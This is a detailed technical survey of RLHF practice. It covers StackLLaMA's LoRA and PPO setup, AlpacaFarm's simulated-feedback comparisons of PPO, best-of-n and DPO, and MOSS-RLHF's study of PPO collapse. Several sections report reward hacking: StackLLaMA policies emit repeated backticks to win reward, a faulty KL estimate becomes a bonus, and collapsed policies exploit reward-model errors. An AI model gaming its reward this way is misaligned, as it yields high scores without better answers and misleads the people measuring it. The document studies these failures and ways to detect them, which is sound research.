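$W$ is a frozen $d \times d$ matrix, $A$ is $r \times d$, and $B$ is $d \times r$. The rank $r$ sets the number of trainable weights, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. For supervised fine-tuning, the team used $r = 16$ and $\alpha = 32$, so the model adds $2BA$ to $W$. In LLaMA-7B, $d$ is 4,096, so an attention matrix has about 16.8 million weights. $A$ and $B$ together have 131,072, under 1% as many, and Adam keeps running averages only for those.

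Hugging Face's rule of thumb is that the whole setup needs 1.2 to 1.4 GB of memory per billion parameters, depending on batch size and text length. For a 7B model, that is 8.4 to 9.8 GB, about an eighth of the 70 GB. Since everything fits on one GPU, adding more is simple. Each GPU holds its own copy and works on a different batch, so the model doesn't have to be split.

| Stage | Training data | LoRA rank | Run |
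|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | subset of over 10 million examples | 16 | a few thousand steps |
| Reward model | 100,000 pairs, one pass | 8 | a few hours on 8 A100s |
| PPO | prompts from Stack Exchange | not given | 20 hours on 24 A100s (80 GB) |

In the first stage, the team also saved computation by packing the text. Language models process text in chunks of fixed length, usually with one example per chunk and empty tokens as padding. If examples of 300, 500 and 900 tokens each get their own chunk of 1,024, about 45% of the positions are padding. Packing joins all the examples into one long stream, with a marker between them, and cuts the stream into full chunks. Every position then contributes to training, but some answers get cut in the middle. The team thought this was worth it with so much data and suggested ordinary padding for smaller datasets.

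After supervised fine-tuning, the team merged the LoRA weights into the original weights, producing a single SFT model that the PPO stage could use as its frozen base.

### The reward model

The second stage used the standard pairwise loss on 100,000 pairs, at most 1% of the dataset. Hugging Face shuffled all the pairs together, as OpenAI had done when its reward model overfitted. The risk of overfitting was smaller here because a random sample of that size contains few pairs from the same question.

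On 50,000 held-out pairs, the reward model picked the higher-scoring answer 67% of the time. Hugging Face acknowledged that this sounds low but argued that the task is very hard even for people. It gave no figure for human accuracy, but its explanation is plausible because the scoring rule can rank an 11-vote answer above a 10-vote one, a difference no reader could reliably detect. OpenAI's and trlX's reward models reached about 72% on pairs that people had compared directly.

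In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that always choosing the longer answer is right on 59.6% of the Stack Exchange pairs. Their LLaMA-7B reward model, trained on 100,000 of these pairs, reached 70%, compared with 67% for StackLLaMA's. The two reward models therefore beat the length baseline by roughly 7 to 10 points.

Rosset and colleagues tested StackLLaMA's reward model and found it weak even on Stack Exchange questions. For each question, they mixed the real answers with about 40 answers to related questions and asked each model to rank them all. A model would score 100 if it always ranked the top-voted answer first, and 50 if it always ranked that answer second. StackLLaMA's reward model scored 26.8, sorting by length scored 15.0 and GPT-4 scored 45.5. The researchers' own 220-million-parameter model scored 64.3 after they added off-topic answers to its training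 data. The test is harsh on StackLLaMA's reward model, which was trained only on pairs of answers to the same question and so had no off-topic answers to learn from.

The reward model agreed with human labelers on 56.1% of pairs of answers from WebGPT, OpenAI's web-browsing question answerer. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the labelers on 56.7%. The model had learned something about Stack Exchange voting, but that didn't carry over to general questions.

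### PPO on adapters only

The policy was the frozen SFT model plus a new set of LoRA matrices, and PPO updated only the matrices. The reference model was the SFT model without them, so the program only had to run the same weights with the matrices switched off to get the reference probabilities for the KL penalty.

Sharing weights between the policy and the reference model saves one full copy of the model, which is 7 GB in 8-bit. This is only a small part of the overall memory saving. A fully trainable 7B policy and a separate reference model in half precision need 84 GB, while Hugging Face's setup needs about 10 GB by its rule of thumb. The reference model's 14 GB is less than a fifth of that 74 GB difference. The reward model is a separate network in either case. Sharing doesn't reduce computation, since each answer still needs one pass with the LoRA matrices and one without.

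The team trained for 20 hours on 24 A100s, and the average reward leveled off after about 1,000 steps. They said that about 20 hours on 8 A100s also gives decent results. At the $4 per GPU-hour that DeepSpeed-Chat's developers paid, the full run would cost about $1,900 and the smaller one $640. DeepSpeed-Chat's 6.7B run took 4.1 hours on 8 GPUs. Its length and settings were different, so the comparison doesn't show that TRL was slower, but it does show that low memory use didn't make PPO fast. Hugging Face told readers that anyone could run the example on a single GPU. It did fit in one GPU's memory, but the smaller run's 160 GPU-hours would take nearly a week on one A100.

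Hugging Face's written account also leaves out the PPO learning rate and the KL coefficient, two settings that trlX's developers had found critical. Readers had to get them from the training code.

### What went wrong during training

The team described the released model as the product of many experiments, failed runs and searches over settings. They reported three specific problems.

In some runs, the reward suddenly shot up, and from the logs alone these would have looked like the best runs. When the team read the answers, they found mostly repetitions of the three backticks that open a code block in Markdown. Stack Exchange answers with code tend to get more votes, so the reward model had learned to score code blocks highly, and during PPO the marker alone was enough to get a high score. The team saw this kind of reward over-optimization fairly rarely and relied on the KL penalty to prevent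 it.

The KL penalty sometimes went negative. KL divergence can never be below zero, but TRL estimates it from the tokens the policy generated, using the log-ratio from the reward formula. Suppose the policy gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference model gives each 0.5. The log-ratios are $\ln(0.8/0.5) \approx 0.47$ and $\ln(0.2/0.5) \approx -0.92$. The second is negative, but the policy generates that token only a fifth of the time, so the average is $0.8 \times 0.47 - 0.2 \times 0.92 \approx 0.19$.

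That average is only guaranteed to be positive if tokens are sampled from the policy's own distribution, and some generation settings change that distribution. A minimum answer length, for example, blocks the token that ends the answer. If the first token above is the end token and is blocked, the second token comes up every time and the estimate is always −0.92. The reward formula subtracts the penalty, so a negative penalty becomes a bonus. If the policy's probability for the forced token were 0.01, the log-ratio would be −3.9, and with a KL coefficient of 0.05 ten such tokens would add about 2 points to the reward. PPO then reinforces whatever led to those tokens, regardless of the quality of the answer. Padding after finished answers in a batch causes the same problem, because the policy may give padding tokens very high or very low probabilities.

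Setting a minimum length can cause a bug that is easy to miss, because the setting has no obvious connection to the penalty. The team advised starting with plain sampling and adding more complex generation settings only later.

The third problem was occasional spikes in the training loss, which could cause further instability. The team had not explained or fixed these spikes, and promised to add any solution they found to TRL.

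### Did PPO improve on the SFT model?

Hugging Face published the reward curve, the demo and a sample answer, but no win rate against the SFT model from people or an automatic judge. It called the sample answer coherent but warned readers not to trust its advice. The team knew the comparison was missing, since their conclusion tells readers that they must evaluate a trained model and compare it with others. *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, a later version of the tutorial in the toolkit's documentation, refers readers back to the original post for evaluation.

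The reward curve shows that PPO raised the reward model's score, but it isn't good evidence that the answers improved, because the runs that produced strings of backticks also had rising curves.

Singhal and colleagues later ran the missing comparison between PPO and SFT models on a close copy of the setup. They started from TRL's public SFT model, used LLaMA-7B with rank-16 LoRA, and trained with PPO against their own reward model. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators, which are prompted OpenAI models, judged the answers to 500 held-out questions. The PPO model beat the SFT model 58% of the time, and its answers averaged 257 tokens, up from 203.

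They then replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

With the target length $L$ set to 250 tokens, the reward peaks at exactly that length. PPO with this formula beat the SFT model 59% of the time. Sampling eight answers from the SFT model and keeping the longest won 57% of the time without any reinforcement learning. With 500 questions, differences of a point or two are noise, so the reward model trained on 100,000 pairs added nothing that these judges could detect. The judges may favor longer answers, and the released StackLLaMA model could have done better or worse than this copy.

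But the votes contained more than a preference for length. Singhal and colleagues retrained the reward model after removing pairs until the longer answer was no more likely to be preferred. The reward model's accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, but the PPO model trained against it wrote shorter answers than the SFT model, averaging 148 tokens, and beat the standard PPO model 57% of the time. The same change made the PPO model worse on a dialogue dataset, so balancing by length is not a general fix. But on Stack Exchange data the less accurate reward model produced the better policy, so the 67% reward model accuracy that Hugging Face reported is a poor guide to how well its PPO run worked.

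## AlpacaFarm: comparing PPO with simpler methods using simulated feedback

StackLLaMA's developers never measured whether their PPO model beat the SFT model it started from. In May 2023, Dubois and colleagues at Stanford released AlpacaFarm, which replaces human labelers with prompted OpenAI models to make such tests cheap enough to run routinely. They used it to compare PPO with several simpler ways of learning from the same preference pairs, then repeated the most important comparisons with paid human labelers.

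### The simulator

The group started from the 52,000 instructions and answers used to train Alpaca, an instruction-following version of LLaMA 7B that Stanford had put online that March. They used 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 instructions for collecting preference pairs, 20,000 unlabeled instructions for methods such as PPO that generate their own answers, and 2,000 for validation. They kept the remaining 10,000 for later.

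Every method started from SFT 10k, a LLaMA 7B model fine-tuned on the first 10,000 examples. SFT 10k wrote two answers to each instruction in the preference split, and an annotator chose the better one. The pairs therefore compare the SFT model's own answers, as OpenAI's did, rather than human-written ones, as in OpenAssistant's.

AlpacaFarm has 13 simulated annotators, each a prompt for an OpenAI model. Five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use text-davinci-003. The prompts differ in their worked examples, their format and how many pairs they present at once. Two of the GPT-4 prompts ask the model to prefer long or short answers. The annotators tended to choose whichever answer came first, so AlpacaFarm randomized the order.

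People also contradict themselves, and AlpacaFarm imitates this by flipping 25% of the training labels. It does this by replacing half of the labels with coin tosses, which are wrong half the time. This also halves the price, because only the other half require calls to OpenAI's models. Per 1,000 labels, simulated feedback costs $6 for training and $12 for evaluation, where no labels are flipped, while crowdworkers cost $300.

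Dubois and colleagues estimated that a whole experiment, with 10,000 training labels and one evaluation, would cost $70 with simulated feedback and $3,150 with human feedback, a 45-fold saving. The saving depends on which labelers a lab would otherwise hire. In slides from October 2023, Dubois and colleagues put the cost of human feedback at $2,000 per 1,000 labels, almost seven times the figure in the paper.

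To check the simulated annotators, the team tested 34 crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' choices more than 70% of the time. Without label flips, the simulated pool matched the majority vote of three crowdworkers on 65% of pairs. Another crowdworker, whose vote was not counted in that majority, matched it on 66%.

Both figures are low, given that guessing would score 50%. The two answers in a pair came from the same model and sometimes differed only in punctuation, so many comparisons had no clear winner. The labels used for training were even noisier. If half of them are random, their expected agreement with the human majority is $0.5 \times 65\% + 0.5 \times 50\% = 57.5\%$. The team also dropped one crowdworker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. This makes the comparison slightly circular, although removing one of 16 workers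 probably changed little.

### The methods

Two of the methods learn from the preference pairs without a reward model. Binary FeedME adapts the method OpenAI used for text-davinci-002 and continues supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer in each pair. Binary reward conditioning trains on both answers, with a marker in front of each labeling it as preferred or rejected. The trained model then receives the "preferred" marker whenever it answers a question.

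The other four methods use a reward model, which the team trained on the 10,000 pairs with the standard pairwise loss.

Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers to a question with the SFT model and gives the user the one with the highest reward model score. The SFT model needs no further training, but answering each question takes $n$ times as much compute.

Expert iteration moves this extra computation into training. AlpacaFarm ran best-of-n on the 20,000 unlabeled instructions, then fine-tuned the SFT model on the selected answers. Other researchers had repeated this cycle several times, but AlpacaFarm reported results for a single round.

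Quark repeatedly samples answers from the current policy, sorts them into bins by reward and fine-tunes on them, with a KL penalty to limit drift. The original version keeps old samples in a growing pool, and one variant trains on every bin. To save time, AlpacaFarm trained only on the best bin and discarded old samples after each round. The original also includes a term that encourages varied output, but AlpacaFarm found that even small amounts of it made the text much less fluent.

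PPO maximized the same KL-penalized reward as InstructGPT, without the extra term for pretraining data. It drew its prompts from the 20,000 unlabeled instructions.

The team then tested every model on 805 instructions from five public test sets, including OpenAssistant's and Anthropic's. Judges compared each answer with one from text-davinci-003, and a model's win rate was the share of comparisons it won. To check that these instructions resembled real use, the team also tested the models on 200 questions that people had typed into the Alpaca demo. The simulated win rates on the two sets were strongly correlated ($r^2 = 0.97$).

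### Which methods improved on supervised fine-tuning

The first column below gives results for models trained and judged with simulated feedback, and the second for models trained and judged with human feedback. The exceptions are the OpenAI models and the plain LLaMA 7B, which Dubois and colleagues evaluated but did not train. They added the row for DPO, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs, in a later version of the paper.

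| Model or method | Simulated win rate (%) | Human win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT | 61.4 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| DPO | 46.8 | not tested |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| SFT 52k (all the Alpaca data) | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| SFT 10k | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Quark | 35.6 | not tested |
| Binary reward conditioning | 32.4 | not tested |
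| text-davinci-001 | 24.4 | 32.5 |
| LLaMA 7B | 11.3 | 6.5 |

Most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, which raised LLaMA's human win rate from 6.5% to 44.3%. PPO added another 10.8 points. Most of these figures have a standard error of about 1.7 points, so PPO's gain over SFT 10k is very unlikely to be chance. PPO's lead over best-of-1024 is less certain. It was 1.8 points in simulation, which could easily be chance, and 4.4 points with human evaluators, which is a little under two standard errors of the difference.

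These results bear on whether fine-tuning on highly rated samples could replace reinforcement learning, a question text-davinci-002 had raised. Binary FeedME did no better than SFT 10k in simulation and did worse with people. But it is a weak version of OpenAI's method, which used only top-rated samples, because it trains on the better of two answers even when both are mediocre. Expert iteration is a closer match because it selects the best of many samples, yet with people it beat SFT 10k by only 1.4 points.

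Expert iteration also scored 3 to 5 points below best-of-n, even though it trained on best-of-n's answers. Dubois and colleagues took this to suggest that it is hard to train a model to match best-of-n's quality in one attempt, and that more complex algorithms such as PPO might be worth using. They gave each method at least three tuning runs and warned that more careful tuning could change how PPO compares with expert iteration and Quark.

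The two columns rank the methods in nearly the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98 (1 means identical rankings). That figure includes GPT-4, plain LLaMA and other models that Dubois and colleagues didn't train, which differ so much in quality that almost any judge would order them correctly. For the six models they did train, they report a correlation of 0.94, and only SFT 10k and SFT 52k change order between the columns. In the full table, PPO and ChatGPT also trade places.

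The simulator is less reliable for absolute win rates. Simulated annotators favored text from the model they ran on, and four of the 13 ran on text-davinci-003, the opponent in every comparison. This may be why all six of the team's models scored lower with simulated annotators than with people. GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which the other nine annotators ran on, scored higher in simulation.

### Why PPO's lead over ChatGPT means little

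In AlpacaFarm's human evaluation, a 7B model trained with PPO had a win rate of 55.1% against text-davinci-003, compared with 52.9% for ChatGPT. This difference is within the noise. Even a larger one would have been weak evidence that the PPO model was better, because AlpacaFarm told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters to match the length of other models' answers. ChatGPT's answers averaged only 333 characters, while those of the PPO model trained on human feedback averaged 683 after 40 training steps.

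Crowdworkers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and simulated annotators did so 64% of the time. Answers with lists won 69% of the time with people and 63% in simulation. When the Stanford team later tested ChatGPT without the length limit on AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark with slightly different simulated judges, ChatGPT won 89% of comparisons, compared with 44% for the PPO model. The team did not expect a 7B model to substantially outperform ChatGPT.

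The same preference may account for part of PPO's gain over SFT 10k, whose answers averaged 278 characters. But length can't explain all the results. SFT 52k's answers were longer than SFT 10k's, averaging 383 characters, yet did worse in human evaluation. Plain LLaMA's answers averaged 950 characters and lost almost every comparison.

Longer answers also gave the models more chances to make things up. When asked "Who made Berlin?", SFT 10k answered only that the German people did. The PPO model trained on simulated feedback wrote a long history in which the "Tubal and Jabal tribes" arrived around 2300 BC and the Romans later conquered the city. Dubois and colleagues wrote that they could not tell whether PPO and the other methods had improved the models' knowledge or truthfulness.

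### Over-optimization and noisy labels

The team saved the policy at several points during PPO and plotted its win rate against the reward model's average score. With human labels, the win rate first rose with the score, then fell as the score kept rising. The win rate of best-of-$n$ also rose and then fell as $n$ increased. StackLLaMA's developers had noticed the same over-optimization when their model filled its answers with backticks, but the AlpacaFarm team could measure when it began.

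PPO produced its best models between steps 40 and 80 of a 390-step run. Each step used 512 rollouts, so the full run covered the 20,000 unlabeled instructions ten times, but the best models came after only one or two passes. Anyone who kept only the final model would have missed the best one. The logged reward would not have shown the problem, since it is the reward model's own score.

AlpacaFarm found that best-of-n worked best with $n$ around 16. Its main results list best-of-1024 at 50.7% in human evaluation, while a separate comparison lists best-of-16 at 51%. Either the extra thousand or so answers per question did not improve the result, or the two labels refer to the same model.

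AlpacaFarm next replaced the 13 noisy annotators with a single deterministic GPT-4 prompt (temperature 0). This annotator agreed with people better than many of the prompts in the pool, but it hid the over-optimization because win rates kept rising. It also made best-of-1024 appear much better than PPO, the opposite of the human result. A researcher using this simpler simulator would have chosen the wrong method and trained for too long.

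The team's explanation is that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model. A consistent annotator's choices follow a pattern that a reward model can learn well from 10,000 pairs. Noisy labels leave the reward model with more errors, and optimization finds the answers that those errors reward. The team measured consistency by how often a single label disagreed with the majority of three others. This happened 35% of the time for people, 43% for the simulator's training labels and 10% for the GPT-4 prompt. The GPT-4 experiment also used the same prompt as labeler and judge, so the judge would not penalize a policy for learning the prompt's quirks.

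Further tests with best-of-n showed that the flipped labels caused more of the effect than the use of many annotators. AlpacaFarm tested flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced over-optimization. That is a reasonable way to build a simulator, but the resulting curves show only that this kind of noise is enough to cause over-optimization. They can't independently confirm that label noise causes it with human feedback.

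### Models trained on simulated labels, judged by people

Dubois and colleagues also tested whether a model trained in the simulator would be good enough to use without retraining on human labels. Crowdworkers compared answers from three PPO models, each trained on a different kind of label, with answers from text-davinci-003. The model trained on human labels won 55% of comparisons, the one trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt won 50%, and the one trained on AlpacaFarm's standard noisy labels won 43%. SFT 10k, the starting point for all three, won 44%.

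Training with PPO on the noisy labels raised the simulated win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%, but human judges saw no improvement. AlpacaFarm used the same pool of prompts to label the training data and to judge the PPO model, so the policy could raise its win rate by learning the preferences specific to that pool. Simulated win rates are therefore weaker evidence that a given model has improved, even though the simulator ranked the methods in almost the same order as people did.

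Dubois and colleagues described this as a tradeoff between a simulator that behaves like people and one that trains good models. They recommended the noisy annotators for comparing methods and the single GPT-4 prompt for training a model to deploy. As they acknowledged, both uses depend on an annotator much more capable than the model being trained, and a lab building the most capable model has no such annotator.

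### What the team changed to make PPO work

AlpacaFarm based its PPO code on OpenAI's 2019 release and changed two easily overlooked parts of the algorithm.

The first concerned how advantages were normalized. Each step's 512 rollouts went through two epochs of updates in smaller groups (minibatches) of 256. Existing programs tended to normalize advantages within each minibatch, which the team found made training unstable when minibatches were small. Suppose one minibatch happens to contain good answers and has an average advantage of 0.5, while another has an average of −0.5. A token with an advantage of 0.2 would become less likely in the first and more likely in the second. The team instead normalized across all 512 rollouts, so every token in a step had the same baseline.

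The second was the value model's starting point. Following Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT paper, the team started it from the reward model instead of the SFT model. In early experiments, this let the policy reach much higher reward model scores, which showed that PPO optimized better but not that its answers had improved.

The KL coefficient also needed care. The team settled on 0.02 for human labels, the same value as InstructGPT's, and 0.002 for simulated labels.

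The size of the rewards explains part of the difference. Under the pairwise loss, the gap between two answers' scores is the log-odds that a labeler prefers the first. If the simulator flips a quarter of its labels, even a perfect reward model can predict a preference with at most 75% confidence, which corresponds to a gap of $\ln(0.75/0.25) \approx 1.1$. A labeler who chooses the same answer 95% of the time allows a gap of 2.9. When the gaps are smaller, the same penalty outweighs more of the reward, so the coefficient has to be lower. This doesn't account for a factor of ten, and the team said the right value also depends on when the run stops.

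A researcher who tuned PPO in the simulator and then switched to human labels would therefore have started with a penalty ten times too weak. Dubois and colleagues warned that AlpacaFarm is not suited to choosing a method's exact settings, only the method itself.

The other settings were fairly conventional. The learning rate peaked at $10^{-5}$ and fell to zero over the run, and the KL coefficient stayed fixed. The team set $\lambda$ to 1, which makes the advantage estimates noisiest and relies least on the value model.

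### A conclusion that DPO undercut

The results table in the NeurIPS 2023 version of AlpacaFarm did not include DPO. Neither binary FeedME nor binary reward conditioning had improved on SFT 10k, and Dubois and colleagues concluded that a reward model "may be an important ingredient" in learning from preference pairs. This tentative conclusion fit the results they had at the time.

The later version of the paper adds DPO, which has no separate reward model. After one pass over the 10,000 pairs, DPO had a simulated win rate of 46.8 ± 1.7%, compared with 46.8 ± 1.8% for PPO. That version keeps the sentence about the reward model, although DPO's result is a clear counterexample. FeedME and reward conditioning probably failed because they made poor use of the comparisons. FeedME ignores the rejected answers, and reward conditioning trains on both answers by imitation, without comparing them directly.

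DPO, the simpler method, did as well as PPO when trained on noisy simulated labels, but only in simulated evaluation, because AlpacaFarm did not have people judge the DPO model. The simulator had already overstated the value of PPO trained on its own labels, and it could have overstated DPO's too.

### Was PPO unaffordable?

The best PPO models took less than two hours to train on one machine with eight A100s. That is at most 16 GPU-hours, or about $64 at the $4 per GPU-hour that DeepSpeed-Chat's developers paid. StackLLaMA's full run took 480 GPU-hours. Much of the difference comes from stopping early, after 80 steps, which generate only about 41,000 answers.

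DPO took less than three hours on four A100s, or under 12 GPU-hours. In this setup, that was only slightly less compute than a PPO run stopped at its peak, though PPO also needed a reward model. Expert iteration took longer than either, because sampling 16 answers to each of the 20,000 instructions took about four hours before fine-tuning began.

The two-hour figure applies only if the researcher already knows when to stop. At the same speed, all 390 steps would take up to about ten hours and cost about $310. Finding the best stopping point requires saving models during training and evaluating each one, which costs about $10 per model with simulated judges or $242 with crowdworkers. Ten full-length tuning runs would cost about as much as the $3,000 the team paid for its 10,000 human labels.

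These costs are not trivial, but a university group with an eight-GPU machine could afford them. Hugging Face's 2022 guide estimated that RLHF usually needs around 50,000 labeled samples, and AlpacaFarm's gain with human labels came from a fifth as many. However, these figures are for a 7B model, short answers and single-turn instructions that the team described as relatively simple.

The estimate also leaves out the work of getting PPO to run properly. In their October 2023 slides, Dubois and colleagues cited the difficulty of getting reinforcement learning to work as one obstacle to this research.

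## MOSS-RLHF: why PPO runs collapsed and how PPO-max kept them stable

The trlX, StackLLaMA and AlpacaFarm teams all described PPO runs that went wrong, but mostly as obstacles to producing a finished model. In July 2023, Zheng and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance published a study of the failures themselves. They let a basic PPO program run until it went bad and recorded what changed along the way. They then ran ablations, changing one component at a time, to find which common PPO tricks kept training stable. They named the resulting combination PPO-max.

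The MOSS team also published more than most groups. The project's code page, *MOSS RLHF* (2023), lists the training code, reward models in Chinese and English, and the English models from before and after PPO, all released within days of the report. The team withheld its Chinese SFT model, which the ablation runs started from, so outsiders could rerun the English pipeline but could not repeat the ablations exactly.

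### The setup

The base model was OpenChineseLLaMA, a version of LLaMA 7B further pretrained on Chinese text. After supervised fine-tuning, it became both the policy and the reference model. The value model started as a copy of the reward model, as in InstructGPT.

| Part of the run | Setting |
|---|---|
| SFT data | 1 million instruction examples, 600,000 of them multi-turn, for 2 epochs |
| SFT learning rate | $9.5 \times 10^{-6}$, falling to a tenth of that |
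| PPO prompts | 8,000 on harmlessness and 20,000 on helpfulness |
| Batch for sampling answers | 128 |
| Batch for updating the models | 32 |
| Policy learning rate | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Value model learning rate | $1.65 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Each machine | eight A100s (80 GB), 1 TB of memory, 128 CPUs |

The policy's learning rate is very low, at about a nineteenth of the rate for supervised fine-tuning and a twentieth of AlpacaFarm's peak. trlX's developers had recommended a tenth of the supervised rate. A step therefore moves the model by a different amount in each project, so their step counts aren't directly comparable.

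Memory was tight even on eight large GPUs. The team split the work with ZeRO-2, a DeepSpeed method that divides the gradients and Adam's averages among the GPUs but keeps a full copy of the weights on each one. Four 7B models in half precision take 56 GB per GPU, and each GPU's share of the averages adds 14 GB, which leaves about 10 GB for everything else. This is presumably why the team also used gradient checkpointing, which recomputes activations during the update instead of storing them.

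For the ablations, Zheng and colleagues used a random subset of the training data and stopped each run once they could compare it with the others. The results therefore show how the runs behaved, but they are weak evidence of how good the finished models would have been.

### What a collapsing run looked like

In the basic PPO run, the policy's win rate against the SFT model it started from fell as the reward model's score rose. Human judges and GPT-4 both found that higher-scoring policies did not give better answers. The usual charts didn't show this problem, because the training losses converged smoothly and the reward kept rising, but the team also tracked the win rate during training, which most projects didn't do.

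The answers had become uniformly longer, and the policy assigned much higher probability to each token it generated. It had also moved far from the reference model. Zheng and colleagues called this pattern collapse, where the policy responds to every prompt with a few patterns that the reward model scores abnormally highly, as in the extreme case of StackLLaMA's backticks.

On a fixed set of prompts, the distribution of reward scores kept the same shape during the stable part of training, then grew a long tail of very high scores after the collapse. The team's explanation is that each prompt has its own reward ceiling, since an honest answer to a simple question can earn only so much. A policy that keeps gaining reward past that ceiling must be exploiting the reward model's mistakes. If so, the best policy appears before the visible collapse, which fits AlpacaFarm's finding that its best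 PPO models came in the first fifth of a run.

Zheng and colleagues found that the collapsed policy's answers lay outside the range of text that the reward model had learned to judge. A later experiment with checkable answers supports blaming the reward model for the collapse, rather than PPO itself. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) compares PPO on number puzzles using either the true score or a trained reward model as the reward. With the true score, performance improved throughout. With the reward model, it improved for 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level, as the policy began producing kinds of answers the reward model had never seen.

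### Three measures to watch instead of reward

Since reward and loss looked fine throughout, the team compared good runs with bad ones to find measures that distinguished them. They chose answer length, perplexity, and the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model.

Perplexity measures how uncertain the policy is about its own tokens:

$$\text{perplexity}(y) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

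Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. If the policy gives each token a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A collapsed policy that gives each token a probability of 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.25, so its choices are close to deterministic.

Suppose the reference model would still give those tokens a probability of 0.25. Each token then adds $\ln(0.8/0.25) \approx 1.16$ to the log-ratio, for a total of about 116 over a 100-token answer. With the same probabilities, a 300-token answer would total about 349. The three measures are therefore connected, because greater certainty and greater length both raise the total divergence.

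These measures are useful because none of them depends on the reward model. A policy that exploits errors in the reward model raises its own reward, but the measures still show when its answers have become longer or more predictable. They also take almost no extra computation, because PPO already computes the probabilities, whereas a win rate requires judges.

These measures have limits. Zheng and colleagues said they could spot serious deviations promptly but found it hard to tell apart two models of similar ability. A rise in one measure can also be harmless. AlpacaFarm's answers more than doubled in length during PPO, and crowdworkers preferred them. The KL estimate is reliable only if the sampling behind it is, and in StackLLaMA a minimum answer length pushed the estimate below zero.

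Anthropic had already looked for a regular relationship between divergence and reward. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the reward model's score rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a policy this is what one would expect, because the gain in reward is proportional to the size of the change, while the divergence is proportional to its square:

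$$\Delta r \propto \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\phi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

When reward rises in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, doubling the reward gain requires four times the divergence. The Anthropic team suggested that departures from this predictable curve might help detect unexpected behavior during training. Zheng and colleagues found only a weak relationship in their smaller models, so a group training a 7B model could not rely on such departures to reveal problems and had to watch for sudden changes.

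### Rescaling the reward and the advantage

The first group of ablations changed the numbers used in the policy update. Programmers in other areas of reinforcement learning routinely rescale rewards and advantages to keep them in a steady range, and Engstrom and colleagues had traced much of PPO's reported gains to small coding choices like these in 2020.

**Reward scaling** divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running sum of past rewards. Runs collapsed in much the same way with and without it. trlX's developers, however, had found that dividing by a running standard deviation helped significantly. One possible reason for the difference is that trlX's runs also had a KL penalty, and dividing the reward changes its size relative to the penalty. If the MOSS-RLHF scaling runs had no such penalty, as the report's contrast between the two sets of runs suggests, scaling could not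 have had this effect.

**Reward normalization and clipping** goes further. It subtracts the mean of past scores, divides by their standard deviation, and cuts off whatever falls outside a fixed range:

$$\tilde{r}(x,y) = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r_\theta(x,y) - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},\ -c,\ c\right)$$

Suppose past scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. A score of 1.4 normalizes to 0.2. A score of 5 normalizes to 2, which is clipped to 0.3 when $c = 0.3$. A score of 9 is also clipped to 0.3, so the policy gets no extra reward for extremely high scores. If scores followed a bell curve, about three quarters of them would be clipped, and most rewards would indicate little more than whether an answer scored above or below average.

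Strict reward clipping kept training steady for a while. All the settings behaved alike early on, but later the runs with wider limits moved further from the starting policy and reached higher rewards. Even with the limit at $c = 0.3$, the length, perplexity and divergence curves were still drifting, which Zheng and colleagues took to mean that longer training would lead to collapse. A clipped reward still favors answers above the running average, and that average rises as the policy improves, so there is always some pressure on the policy to change. The team recommended a fairly loose limit along with some other constraint.

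**Advantage normalization and clipping** applies the same treatment to the advantages. Clipping them tightly worked about as well as clipping the reward tightly, but the limit was harder to set, so the team recommended intervening on the reward instead. The report describes normalizing advantages within each minibatch, which AlpacaFarm's developers had found unstable when minibatches were small. The MOSS-RLHF runs were more likely to have this problem because they updated on 32 samples at a time, compared with 256 in AlpacaFarm.

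Combining these measures could also destabilize training, because operations on the advantage and on the value model's loss worked against each other. Of the combinations the team tried, it singled out two that converged: reward scaling with a clipped value loss, and normalizing and clipping only the reward and the advantage. Turning on every recommended trick at once could make a run less stable than using just two.

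### Holding the policy near its starting point

The second group of ablations limited the policy directly, which Zheng and colleagues called the key factor. With a per-token KL penalty coefficient of 0.05, the measures drifted but, unlike in the earlier runs, recovered later in training. The policy could also train for much longer, and its answers improved while the divergence from the SFT model stayed close to zero.

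Anthropic had used a coefficient of 0.001 and seen little effect, but the penalty may have been too small to have one. For the collapsed answer above, which has a summed log-ratio of 116, a coefficient of 0.05 deducts 5.8 from the reward, more than most reward models would give for the pattern. A coefficient of 0.001 deducts 0.12, which the policy can easily offset with a higher reward-model score. The comparison is loose, though, because the right coefficient also depends on the scale of the reward.

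Other teams settled on similar coefficients for the KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues had found that human ratings were best around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2, even with pretraining data mixed in. Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), published two months after the MOSS-RLHF report, gives 0.04. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the penalty as a typical part of RLHF.

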